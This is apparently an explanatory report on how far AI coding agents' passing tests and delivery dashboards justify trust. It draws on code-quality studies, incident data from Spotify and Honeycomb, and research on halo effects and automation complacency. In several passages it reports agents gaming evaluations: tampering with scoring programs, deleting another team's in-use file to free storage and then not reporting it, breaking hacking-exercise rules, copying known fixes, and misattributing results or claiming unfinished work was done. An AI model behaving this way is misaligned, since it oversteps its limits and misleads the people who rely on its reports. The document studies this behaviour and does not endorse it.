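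The two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and the human code was the better foundation in 64% of them. A small change in how the agent's code handled bad input or errors was a better predictor of this than standard measures of complexity, which did not explain it. For example, human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code carries on with an empty value. Both versions pass the current tests, but a later change may depend on the error. Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures they examined to such a difference, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

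Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design. The follow-up tests were written for projects containing the human code, so they may favor its conventions. The human code also comes from established projects, where it has already passed review and held up in use. And the experiment measures how well an agent can build on the code, which may not match how well a person can.

These results give no sign that stronger models leave code that is easier to extend. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M2.5 solved the most follow-up tasks on human code, but its score also dropped the most when it switched to agent code, by 6.1 points. GPT-5 solved the fewest and dropped only 1.0. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the order was different on the other benchmarks. The experiment also predates the leading models of late 2026, so it can't show whether they have closed the gap.

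Kraishan's data again look better for agents. Judging by the messages on later commits, projects reverted 11.5% of human changes within 90 days of merging, compared with 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% by Cognition's Devin. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Code from each of the five agents needed no more follow-up work per changed line than human code did.

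The two studies are compatible. Patel and colleagues gave the human and agent versions identical follow-up tasks, while Kraishan compared whatever work people had chosen to hand over. Ninety days is also a short time to judge code, and reverts reflect problems that are visible and appear early. A company could reasonably take Kraishan's results as evidence that merged agent code rarely causes more immediate trouble than human code, and still expect slightly more difficulty when its agents start building on each other's work.

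### Passing by a forbidden route

An agent can also reach a good result in a way that its owner would not have allowed. Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing a measure of this in December 2026. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but a dashboard showing free disk space would have recorded a success.

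Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the strongest models cheated very little on this test, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable part of using capable agents. But the range is so wide that a company can't assume its experience with one model will apply to another. Gray Swan's figures compare models only with each other, and don't measure how often a hurried engineer would have deleted the same file.

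A low rate on one set of tasks may not hold on another. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of five leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises. It counted any action that broke the rules or went beyond the permitted scope as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five did so, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models were older than those at the top of Gray Swan's table, and hacking exercises invite rule-breaking more than routine office work does. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and regards its figures as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some. The Decoder reported that AISI also warned that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheated at the same rate, because they could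 find methods that are harder to detect.

Benchmark results are misleading when agents find the answers instead of working them out. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. In METR's August 2025 study, the agent several times found the human developer's solution on GitHub, and METR had to discard those runs. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, saying that it no longer measured the coding ability of leading models.

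When Endor Labs scores agents on security, it disqualifies a solution if the agent took the known fix from the project's history, the web or its memory of the training data. In June, this forced the company to re-score several models whose first results had looked strong (Compagna, 2026). In September, Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reported results with and without remembered solutions. With them, Claude Opus 5 wrote working, secure code in 46.4% of tasks and Fable 5.1 in 41.3%. Without them, Opus 5 fell to 32.4% and Fable 5.1 to 37.4%, which put Fable 5.1 ahead.

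A fix the agent remembers works as well as one it reasons out. But a company's private code has no published fix to remember, so the lower figures better indicate how the agent will do there. Confirmed cases of cheating fell from 40 with Fable 5.0 to 17 with Fable 5.1. On this measure, the newer model passed more tests, and more of its passes came without cheating.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

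The same kind of gap appears outside software, in reports that agents write about their own research. On a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each worked on 15 open scientific problems and wrote papers on the results. An AI judge checked the 135 papers for integrity, and only 21 passed. Commentators tended to describe the failures as fabrication. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) tested that description by checking 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers against the agents' own files.

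About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but they came from a different experiment, measurement or run than the one the paper described. For example, an agent might run the same experiment with several settings and report the accuracy of one as the result of another. Like the coding agent that declared production healthy after checking the previous version, these agents did real work but attributed the result to the wrong thing.

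A quick check usually misses errors of this kind. A reader who searched the agent's files for the misattributed numbers would have found matches for 87–95% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the text around a number with the labels on its possible sources. It certified 85 claims, and human reviewers agreed that 78 of them were traceable to the right work. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also sound. A company could safely use the program to confirm some numbers, but not to conclude that an agent invented the others.

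Human researchers misreport numbers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an analysis of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistent result in about half of the papers. The analysis looked for numbers that contradicted each other within a paper, so it can't show how often people copy a figure from the wrong experiment. Journals seldom receive the files needed to check for this, whereas the benchmark keeps every file an agent produces.

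The agents differed widely in how many of their numbers the program could trace, and these differences were only weakly related to the judge's integrity scores. The judge's standard was also uncertain. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company grade 30 of the papers under the same instructions, it passed twice as many as the original judge had. At least one agent's headline figures satisfied the original judge, although the program could not trace most of the numbers in that agent's papers.

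## What do shipped features and delivery dashboards leave out?

Managers mostly see totals, so a rising total can look like proof that an agent works. In Built In's *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality*, a company reports more than 11,000 merged changes since late 2025 from AirDev, its platform for coding agents, and concludes, "Throughput of merged changes proved the system works." The company does not rely on volume alone, since it also reviews every change and tracks how many fail. But the number of merged changes, which it cites as proof, shows only that the agents' changes passed the company's checks.

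### Which figures rise by themselves

The table lists the usual delivery figures, as DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines them, plus the number of changes merged. The last column shows what happens to each figure if a company doubles its changes while the quality of each change stays the same.

| Figure | What it measures | Effect of doubling the changes |
|---|---|---|
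| Changes merged | Changes that enter the shared code | Doubles |
| Deployment frequency | Releases in a given period | Doubles if each change goes out alone; stays the same on a fixed timetable |
| Lead time | Time from saving a change to running it in production | Stays the same until changes queue for tests or review, then grows |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention | Stays the same if each change goes out alone; rises if releases carry more changes |
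| Time to restore | Time to recover from a failed deployment | Stays the same unless failures start to overlap |

DORA's remaining figure, the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs, behaves much like the change failure rate.

Suppose a company releases each change separately, makes 100 changes a week, and 2% of them fail, which means two failures a week. If agents raise the output to 200 changes and 2% still fail, the company has four failures a week. If each takes an hour to repair, customers face four hours of trouble a week instead of two, even though the failure rate and the time to restore have not changed. To keep customers' experience the same, the company would have to halve its failure rate.

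A company that releases on a timetable would instead see more of its releases fail as it made more changes, even if the changes were no worse. With 14 releases a day and a 1% chance that any change fails, going from two changes per release to four nearly doubles the share of releases that fail, from about 2% to about 3.9%.

The rate can also fall while the number of failures rises. If engineers make 100 changes a week and 5% fail, and agents then add 100 simple library updates of which 1% fail, the overall rate drops from 5% to 3%. But failures rise from five to six, and the engineers' own changes still fail 5% of the time.

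Software can stay stable as output rises. Gene Kim, who worked on DORA's early research, recalls in his foreword to DORA's 2025 report that in 2013 reliability seemed to require smaller and far more frequent deployments. Few teams could release several times a day without automated tests and good monitoring, so a high release frequency was decent evidence that a team had them. Agents can raise the number of changes in a team that has neither, so a high release frequency is probably weaker evidence of stability now than it was then.

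### Spotify's year

In June 2026, Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* described Honk, a background coding agent, as essential to the company's everyday operations. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reported that the number of changes Spotify merged each month had more than doubled, and the company reviewed its quality controls as a result. In a September 2026 post, *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Tyson Singer, the company's head of technology and platforms, described what had gone wrong.

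The first problem was in the system that prepares uploaded songs, podcasts and videos for listeners. When it could not process a file, it sometimes failed without alerting an engineer, so nobody noticed for hours. On June 24, three small things coincided. A scheduled batch job competed with new podcast episodes for computing power, a recent quality improvement had made each episode take more computation to process, and a scheduling bug cut the system's capacity by about 10%. Episodes that normally appeared within minutes took hours. A count of failed deployments would probably not have shown this delay, since the batch job was not a deployment and the quality improvement had worked as intended.

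Spotify also makes automated changes across thousands of services and merges most of them without human involvement once they pass safety checks. Agents now handle some of the harder changes, including a three-day migration of backend services to a new version of Java. This year an automated upgrade of a software library passed all the checks, then failed in production and affected users. Singer does not say whether an AI agent or an older kind of script made the upgrade.

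The third problem came from AI only indirectly, because demand for AI has used up much of the industry's spare computing capacity. When one of Spotify's regions fails, the company moves its traffic to another. Listeners didn't use to notice these moves, but this year they did because the receiving regions had less spare capacity.

The mobile app's problems were the hardest to see. Each release could look healthy while small faults built up across releases or affected only certain phones. Singer describes a cycle more than a decade old in which the company ships features quickly, quality slips in ways its measurements miss, and the company then adds new measurements and recovers. AI has sped up this cycle. In Singer's view, AI-assisted code is not inherently worse, but the company's quality measurements have to keep up with its output.

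Spotify now monitors uploads from end to end, gives new episodes priority over batch jobs, and has fixed the scheduler. It is expanding its ability to undo bad changes, and it schedules automated changes during the working hours of the team that owns the code. After an incident in May, it doubled its reserve capacity at the edge of its network. Nearly all of these measures help detect or contain failures, and would be useful whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

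One customer's experience suggests how much Spotify had been missing. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, recounts publishing a video podcast on Spotify every Wednesday for eighteen months without a serious problem. Then he had problems on three Wednesdays in five weeks. On May 20, new episodes would not publish because engineers had added a validation check without connecting it to the step that triggers publication. On June 17, all of Spotify went down for many users. On June 24, publishing failed again, and Orosz reported it before Spotify's alerts went off. The first version of Spotify's incident report obscured this, and the company corrected the timeline after he complained. By then he had stopped publishing video there. In July, Spotify acknowledged that podcast creators had had "a series of reliability issues" over two months.

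Orosz suspects that Spotify's leaders put AI adoption ahead of reliability, though Singer had told him in March that reliability was by far the higher priority. His evidence is mostly timing and the tone of the company's public talks. The causes Spotify gave for the two publishing failures are problems engineers have always created, and nothing in them suggests that an agent wrote the code. His account is much stronger evidence that Spotify's alerts missed problems its customers could see. According to a summary he quotes, Spotify makes 4,500 production deployments a day. Even if only one in a thousand failed, that would be four or five failed deployments a day.

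### Honeycomb's incident count

Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, published its incident counts alongside its gains. According to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* (2026), merges on a peak weekday rose roughly 2.5-fold, from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. The company says it did this without lowering its standards. Incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 (1.7 times as many) and 53 in the second (2.9 times as many).

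Honeycomb now concludes that incidents grow roughly in line with changes. After the first quarter, incidents seemed to be growing more slowly than changes, which would have meant that each change had become safer, but the next quarter did not bear this out. Incidents may even have grown somewhat faster than changes, because the 2.5 ratio is for peak days, and the same post puts total throughput at about twice its 2025 level.

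None of the incidents was a spectacular failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database. Honeycomb credits its precautions, including code review, narrow access rights and switches that turn off a single feature. The company releases software every hour. *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* describes a typical workday with 12 to 14 deployments carrying about 70 changes, of which the team reverses one to three. A bad change reaches every customer, but usually for less than an hour. On this evidence, keeping the same standards held the risk of a typical change about steady and the damage from each failure small. Customers still experienced more failures, and the engineers who handled them were under strain.

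Honeycomb also found that its records often didn't show which changes involved AI. One of its heaviest Claude Code users had no commits labelled as AI-assisted because that engineer had switched the label off. The label was also missing from 55 of 96 merges by a fully autonomous agent. A vendor's dashboard, however, classed most pull requests as AI work on its loosest setting, before Honeycomb had corrected any data. If a dashboard compares the failure rates of "AI" and "human" changes, each group could therefore include both kinds.

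The software company Intercom reports better results. As Honeycomb summarizes them, Intercom reversed 0.53% of its AI-written backend changes, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones, and downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Honeycomb points out that people may have kept the harder changes for themselves, which would explain part of the gap in reversal rates but less easily the fall in total downtime. Downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds, so more output need not bring more disruption. Intercom had built an unusual amount of tooling for its agents, with a dedicated team, before it let AI approve any changes.

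Neither company is typical. Honeycomb cites a study of about 400 companies by the analytics firm DX, in which a 65% rise in AI use was accompanied by only about 8% more pull requests. Most companies may never have to handle twice as many changes.

### What DORA found, and what it did not

Surveys cover more companies but rely on what people report. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It measured each person's AI adoption by combining their answers about how much they relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. It then estimated how two people with the same traits, environment and working processes would differ if one had adopted AI more fully.

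An organization that uses AI more would report faster delivery, better code and better products, but also less stable delivery. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. A year later, higher adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. DORA's explanation is that AI helps people write code, while stability depends on testing and release processes that have not yet caught up. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because the pressure is always to move faster and stability comes second.

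Code can improve while delivery becomes less stable, as the example with a constant failure rate showed. But respondents were also judging their own code, and people are poor judges of what AI does for them. DORA cites METR's finding that developers who took 19% longer with AI tools believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. The measure of product performance also includes keeping information safe, which few respondents could have checked.

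The survey also can't show that AI caused the instability, since teams under pressure to deliver may both use more AI and release less carefully. Because DORA counts trust as part of adoption, its result could come from a larger volume of code, from people checking it less, or from both. Only reduced checking would support the claim that misplaced trust leads organizations to relax their checks.

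DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating the financial return on AI tools. It counts teams as high-performing only if they combine high throughput with low instability. InfoQ (2026) reported that the guide's sample calculation assumes the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, which costs $344,000 in downtime. If the number of deployments doubled at the same time, the company would have 2.4 times as many failures.

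People often credit DORA with finding that developers using AI complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests, but both figures seem to come from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* attributes them to DORA's 2025 report, and an online fact-check, *R0007/2026-03-20/C015* (2026), rates that attribution "almost certain". But Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* lists both as Faros AI's own 2025 findings, and the page's title may have caused the confusion. The fact-check also says DORA found that delivery performance stayed flat. That matches Faros's table but contradicts DORA's survey, which found higher throughput and higher instability.

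The correction matters because the two sources measure different things. DORA asked people about their experience, while Faros drew on engineering tool records. In 2025, Faros found that pull requests were 154% larger and spent 91% longer in review. Its 2026 figures are much worse for quality, with 54% more bugs per developer and 242.7% more incidents per pull request. That is more than three times the earlier incident rate, whereas Honeycomb's ratio stayed about level. Companies differ in what they record as an incident, and Faros sells a product to companies worried about these problems. Even so, its figures are a reason not to assume that Honeycomb's experience is typical.

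### Costs that come late and costs that never appear

Some problems reach a dashboard only after a company has formed its opinion of its agents. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain had faded after about two months. Their code also became more complex and drew more warnings from static analysis, which searches code for likely faults without running it. Both increases lasted, and the study suggests that they later helped slow the projects down. A manager who assessed Cursor after six weeks would have seen nearly all of the benefit and little of the harm.

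These were open-source projects using tools from 2025 or earlier, and the gain does not always fade. QCon AI's *Reflections on the 2x Initiative at Honeycomb* (2026) reports that Honeycomb's higher merge rate has held steady since April. But its incident figures took a second quarter to become clear, so a few good months are weak evidence either way.

Waiting longer does not reveal a problem that no figure records. When agents make small repairs almost effortless, engineers may keep patching symptoms instead of fixing the cause, and Honeycomb worries about complexity "accumulating off-dashboard" as a result. If development then slows, the dashboard may show a longer lead time, but not how fast the team would have been with simpler code. Delivery figures also leave out strain on the people who respond to incidents, which may stay hidden unless someone asks them about it or they leave. A podcaster's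 move to another platform appears in audience figures, if anywhere, and a flaw that exposes customers' invoices may never appear in any figure.

A company can start measuring some of the problems its dashboards miss, as Spotify did when it began to monitor uploads from end to end. Honeycomb is still deciding what to measure next, and its options include how much work it has to redo over six months and whether customers keep using the features that AI helped build. Until it measures continued use, it will count a feature that customers abandon after a week the same as one they use every day.

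## Why does a good record reassure people about things it did not test?

People who can't inspect a system tend to judge it by its results. Psychologists have described several habits of judgment that could make a manager who sees an agent's good results confident in qualities nobody has checked. Most of their experiments concern medical decisions, aircraft instruments or space missions, so they show that people are prone to such errors, but not how often they make them about AI agents.

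### What people can know about a system

Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation sorts what people know about a system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for.

For a coding agent, the performance people see is mostly passed tests and shipped features. Process includes whether the agent checks who may see an invoice before displaying it, and purpose includes whether its developer trained it to report its work honestly. Performance is the easiest to observe because people see it during ordinary work. To learn about process, somebody has to read session logs, and even those may not show why the agent acted as it did. Outsiders rely largely on the developer's disclosures to learn about an agent's purpose, and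 training doesn't always produce what the developer intended.

People infer qualities they haven't tested from the results they see. If an agent keeps delivering working features, a manager may conclude that it works carefully. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far someone's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. A manager with one level of trust for the whole agent will become more confident in its honesty each time it passes a test, even if the test didn't measure honesty.

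### How results color other judgments

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect. Army officers who rated a man highly on one trait, such as physique, also tended to rate him highly on others, such as intelligence and leadership. The traits were plausibly related, but Thorndike thought the ratings were more closely correlated than the traits themselves could be. The same caution applies to agents. Rabanser and colleagues found that more capable models do tend to break fewer rules, so an agent's ability is some evidence of how it will behave, but it is a mistake to infer too much from it.

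People may not notice when a good record reassures them about things it did not test. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two interviews with the same lecturer, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students were generally unaware that their liking for him had affected these ratings.

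In an experiment closer to a manager's situation, the management researcher Barry Staw (1975) had small groups forecast a company's sales and earnings from its accounts. He then told some groups, chosen at random, that their forecasts had been good and others that theirs had been poor. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered their group as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating. The made-up result changed their account of the work even though they had all been present for it. A manager who sees only that a feature shipped has even less evidence of how the work went to weigh against the result.

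Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments (1988), a physician decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient lived than when the patient died, although they were told the same risk in both cases. Someone who lets an agent release code without review may likewise look like a good judge of agents if nothing breaks.

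### Success by luck

A near miss is an event that could have ended in harm but did not, at least partly by luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat near misses as warnings or as successes. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who, pressed for time, had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw.

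Each participant read one of three endings, and the manager had made the same decisions in all of them. In one, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. In the last, the same problem destroyed the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

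Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants took charge of a Mars rover and learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain. Driving through it carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Half of the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen reported in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011) that about three quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

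Some of this could be sound reasoning. If each storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, a rover would survive three storms only about 22% of the time, so three escapes would be a reason to suspect that 40% was too high. But participants in both groups still put the risk at 40%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether Bayesian updating explained this and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. A manager might agree that unreviewed code is as likely as ever to contain a security flaw, yet feel comfortable releasing it because the last fifty releases caused no trouble.

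Other near misses have the opposite effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". Details of the harm that nearly happened make people more likely to feel vulnerable. If an agent deletes a customer table that an engineer happened to copy that morning, a manager could describe the event as a successful recovery or as the near loss of every customer's data. The second description would probably lead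 to tighter permissions.

Without prompting, people seem to prefer the reassuring interpretation of a near miss. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, calls the research "unequivocal" that near misses are much more often reassuring than alarming. The evidence from real disasters is less one-sided. Dillon recounts a study by Dow and Cutter of Hurricane Bertha, which threatened South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuations for Bertha only slightly affected South Carolinians' decisions about whether to leave.

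The experiments may understate the problem for AI agents in one respect. Participants knew that something had gone wrong with the spacecraft and still gave its manager credit. But a company may not know that its invoice page lets anyone open a stranger's invoice. As long as nobody does, its managers can't tell the near miss from a success, and they have no alarming details to describe.

### Checking less when a system usually works

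Success can also make people less attentive. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people in a flight simulation steer, manage fuel, and watch an automated system that corrected engine faults, all at the same time. The automation caught a constant share of the faults for some participants and a share that kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady automation were much worse than the others at noticing the faults it failed to correct. People noticed nearly all of these faults when watching the engines was their only job.

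Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that people monitor automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling all of it complacency. Someone who checks a reliable system less often may be using their time well. They are complacent only if they check less than they should, given how reliable the system is and how much harm a failure would do. Reviewing a coding agent's work less is not in itself a mistake, but to judge how much checking the agent needs, people have to know how reliable it is on the quality in question.

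Developers who supervise agents have competing tasks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. They also asked how closely people look at an agent's requests to act, such as to run a command or read a file of passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure was 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Many developers who carefully reviewed the code, which everyone would see, gave less attention to actions that might leave no trace in it.

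Seventy percent of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. As in the rover experiment, people may know the risk but act as if it were smaller.

The survey can't show that past success made anyone less careful, because it covered current habits and not the agent's record. Developers who gave agents more freedom did tend to approve more actions without close review, but either habit could have come first. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often but interrupted it more often too. Some experienced users may therefore be supervising the agent by interrupting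 it when needed instead of approving each step.

### Two early studies of programmers

People often cite two experiments as proof that programmers are overconfident about AI. Both used tools that are now old, and neither varied the AI's record of success.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, five short programming tasks that involved security. They randomly gave 33 participants an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of each group whose answer was fully secure.

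| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify its author | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder and no other | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to do worst. On the folder task, users with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant's ability to write secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for users with secure answers. This may be because people who knew more about security both distrusted the assistant and corrected its mistakes.

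One participant's work shows how a test can reassure someone about a quality it does not cover. The assistant produced insecure code for signing messages, which worked except for one missing line. The participant worked out the missing line from the error message, wrote tests to check that the code was correct, and submitted it once it passed. Another participant, who was very weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did", based on a general idea of the machine rather than on its record.

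The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than many summaries suggest. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and allowed for experience and security training, the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The control group was small, and the results on the C task were mixed. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes a separate experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, which used only C and found just 10% more security bugs among people with an assistant. The review also cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions from an assistant had fallen from about 37% to 27%. Today's agents still often leave flaws that functional tests miss, as the SusVibes results showed, but the figures in the table give little indication of how often.

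The other experiment is the METR trial that DORA cites, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards they still estimated a saving of 20%, although tasks had taken 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

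Time is easier to observe than security, and the developers recorded it themselves. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long the other way would have taken. They could see the AI producing code but had no comparison to correct their impression. This may partly explain their mistake, though the trial did not test it. A company that introduces agents everywhere at once is in much the same position, because it sees plenty of output but has no record of what its engineers would have done without the agents.

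The slowdown probably no longer holds. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals extended to 9% more time. These figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR considers the data very weak evidence of how large the speedup is, but its *February 2026 progress report* concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. Developers who now believe that AI saves them time are probably right. The first trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work, in that case by 39 percentage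 points.

### When success does not bring trust

People can also be too quick to reject a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants could earn money by relying on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well business students would do in their courses. Those who had watched the model at work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

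A large drop in trust after one error can be reasonable. In the invoice example, one failed test was strong enough evidence to cancel 13 passes. But participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments lost money by giving up on a model they had seen do better than the alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, so aversion to algorithms is not universal.

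Algorithm aversion offers little protection against hidden flaws, because it is a reaction to errors people see. It could even make them distrust the wrong agent, for example if they lose confidence in one that crashes but still trust one that leaves security holes they haven't noticed.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. This may help explain why many reviewers start out suspicious. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners about reviewing pull requests written by people and by AI. Nearly 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less. For human work, 52.7% reported high or very high initial trust, compared with 15.5% for AI work. When part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to verify it, 43.9% would typically block an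 AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human one.

These reviewers were also less likely to regard test coverage as enough evidence to approve a change when AI had written it than when a human had, and nearly twice as likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves (55.2% against 28.5%). This is direct evidence that passing tests don't automatically reassure people, though it is self-reported. Wu and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution, since people who are strict about code may be lax about an agent's actions.

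Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, found a gap between quality and trust in a large company where agents drafted architecture documents. These documents describe how the parts of a software system fit together. Documents from before the new tools met 58% of a quality checklist on average, while the agents' documents met 89% and varied much less. The agents also had better templates and more background material, so not all of the improvement came from the agents themselves. But when 13 practitioners had an agent regenerate a document and were then interviewed, none expressed unconditional confidence in the diagrams they had watched it produce. Eleven rejected using the agent's output without human review.

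The practitioners had sensible reasons. They wanted to know whether the design itself was sound and how much the agent had guessed, and the checklist measured neither. They distinguished measured qualities from unmeasured ones, as calibrated trust requires. They also said that their trust depended on how many reliable documents they had seen an agent produce, so a longer run of successes might have persuaded them. Klatt and colleagues can't show whether it would, since each person took part in only one session. One participant worried that the polished output would tempt reviewers to skip their checks.

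### Does a passing test change how closely people look?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether seeing tests pass makes people inspect AI-written code less closely. Rahman and colleagues compare eight earlier studies of how people trust, check or review AI-generated code, and none varied the test results people saw.

Related experiments that changed other cues had mixed results. In a study by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarize, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labeling a revision as written by a person or an AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 37 people as they reviewed code changes. Information about the author's experience changed where they looked, but not how well they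 reviewed. If a row of passed tests works the same way, it could redirect reviewers' attention without making them miss more problems.

Observations of developers suggest that visible results matter to at least some of them. Research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that developers sometimes took passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar agent-written code was correct. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 38% relied on automated tests or CI when reviewing an agent's code, fewer than the 56% who inspected the changed lines. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analyzed more than eight hours of video of programmers who built software mainly by talking to an AI. The programmers judged the code by scanning it quickly and trying out the application, and their trust grew through repeated checks like these.

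The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give reviewers the same AI-written changes, some with a planted security flaw, and show only half of the reviewers the test results, all of them passing. They could then compare how long each group spent on the code and how many flaws it found. If the reviewers who saw the results spent less time but found as many flaws, the results would have saved effort without letting more flaws through. If those reviewers found fewer flaws, the results would have reassured them about security, which the tests did not cover.

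## How does a run of successes become an organization's settled belief?

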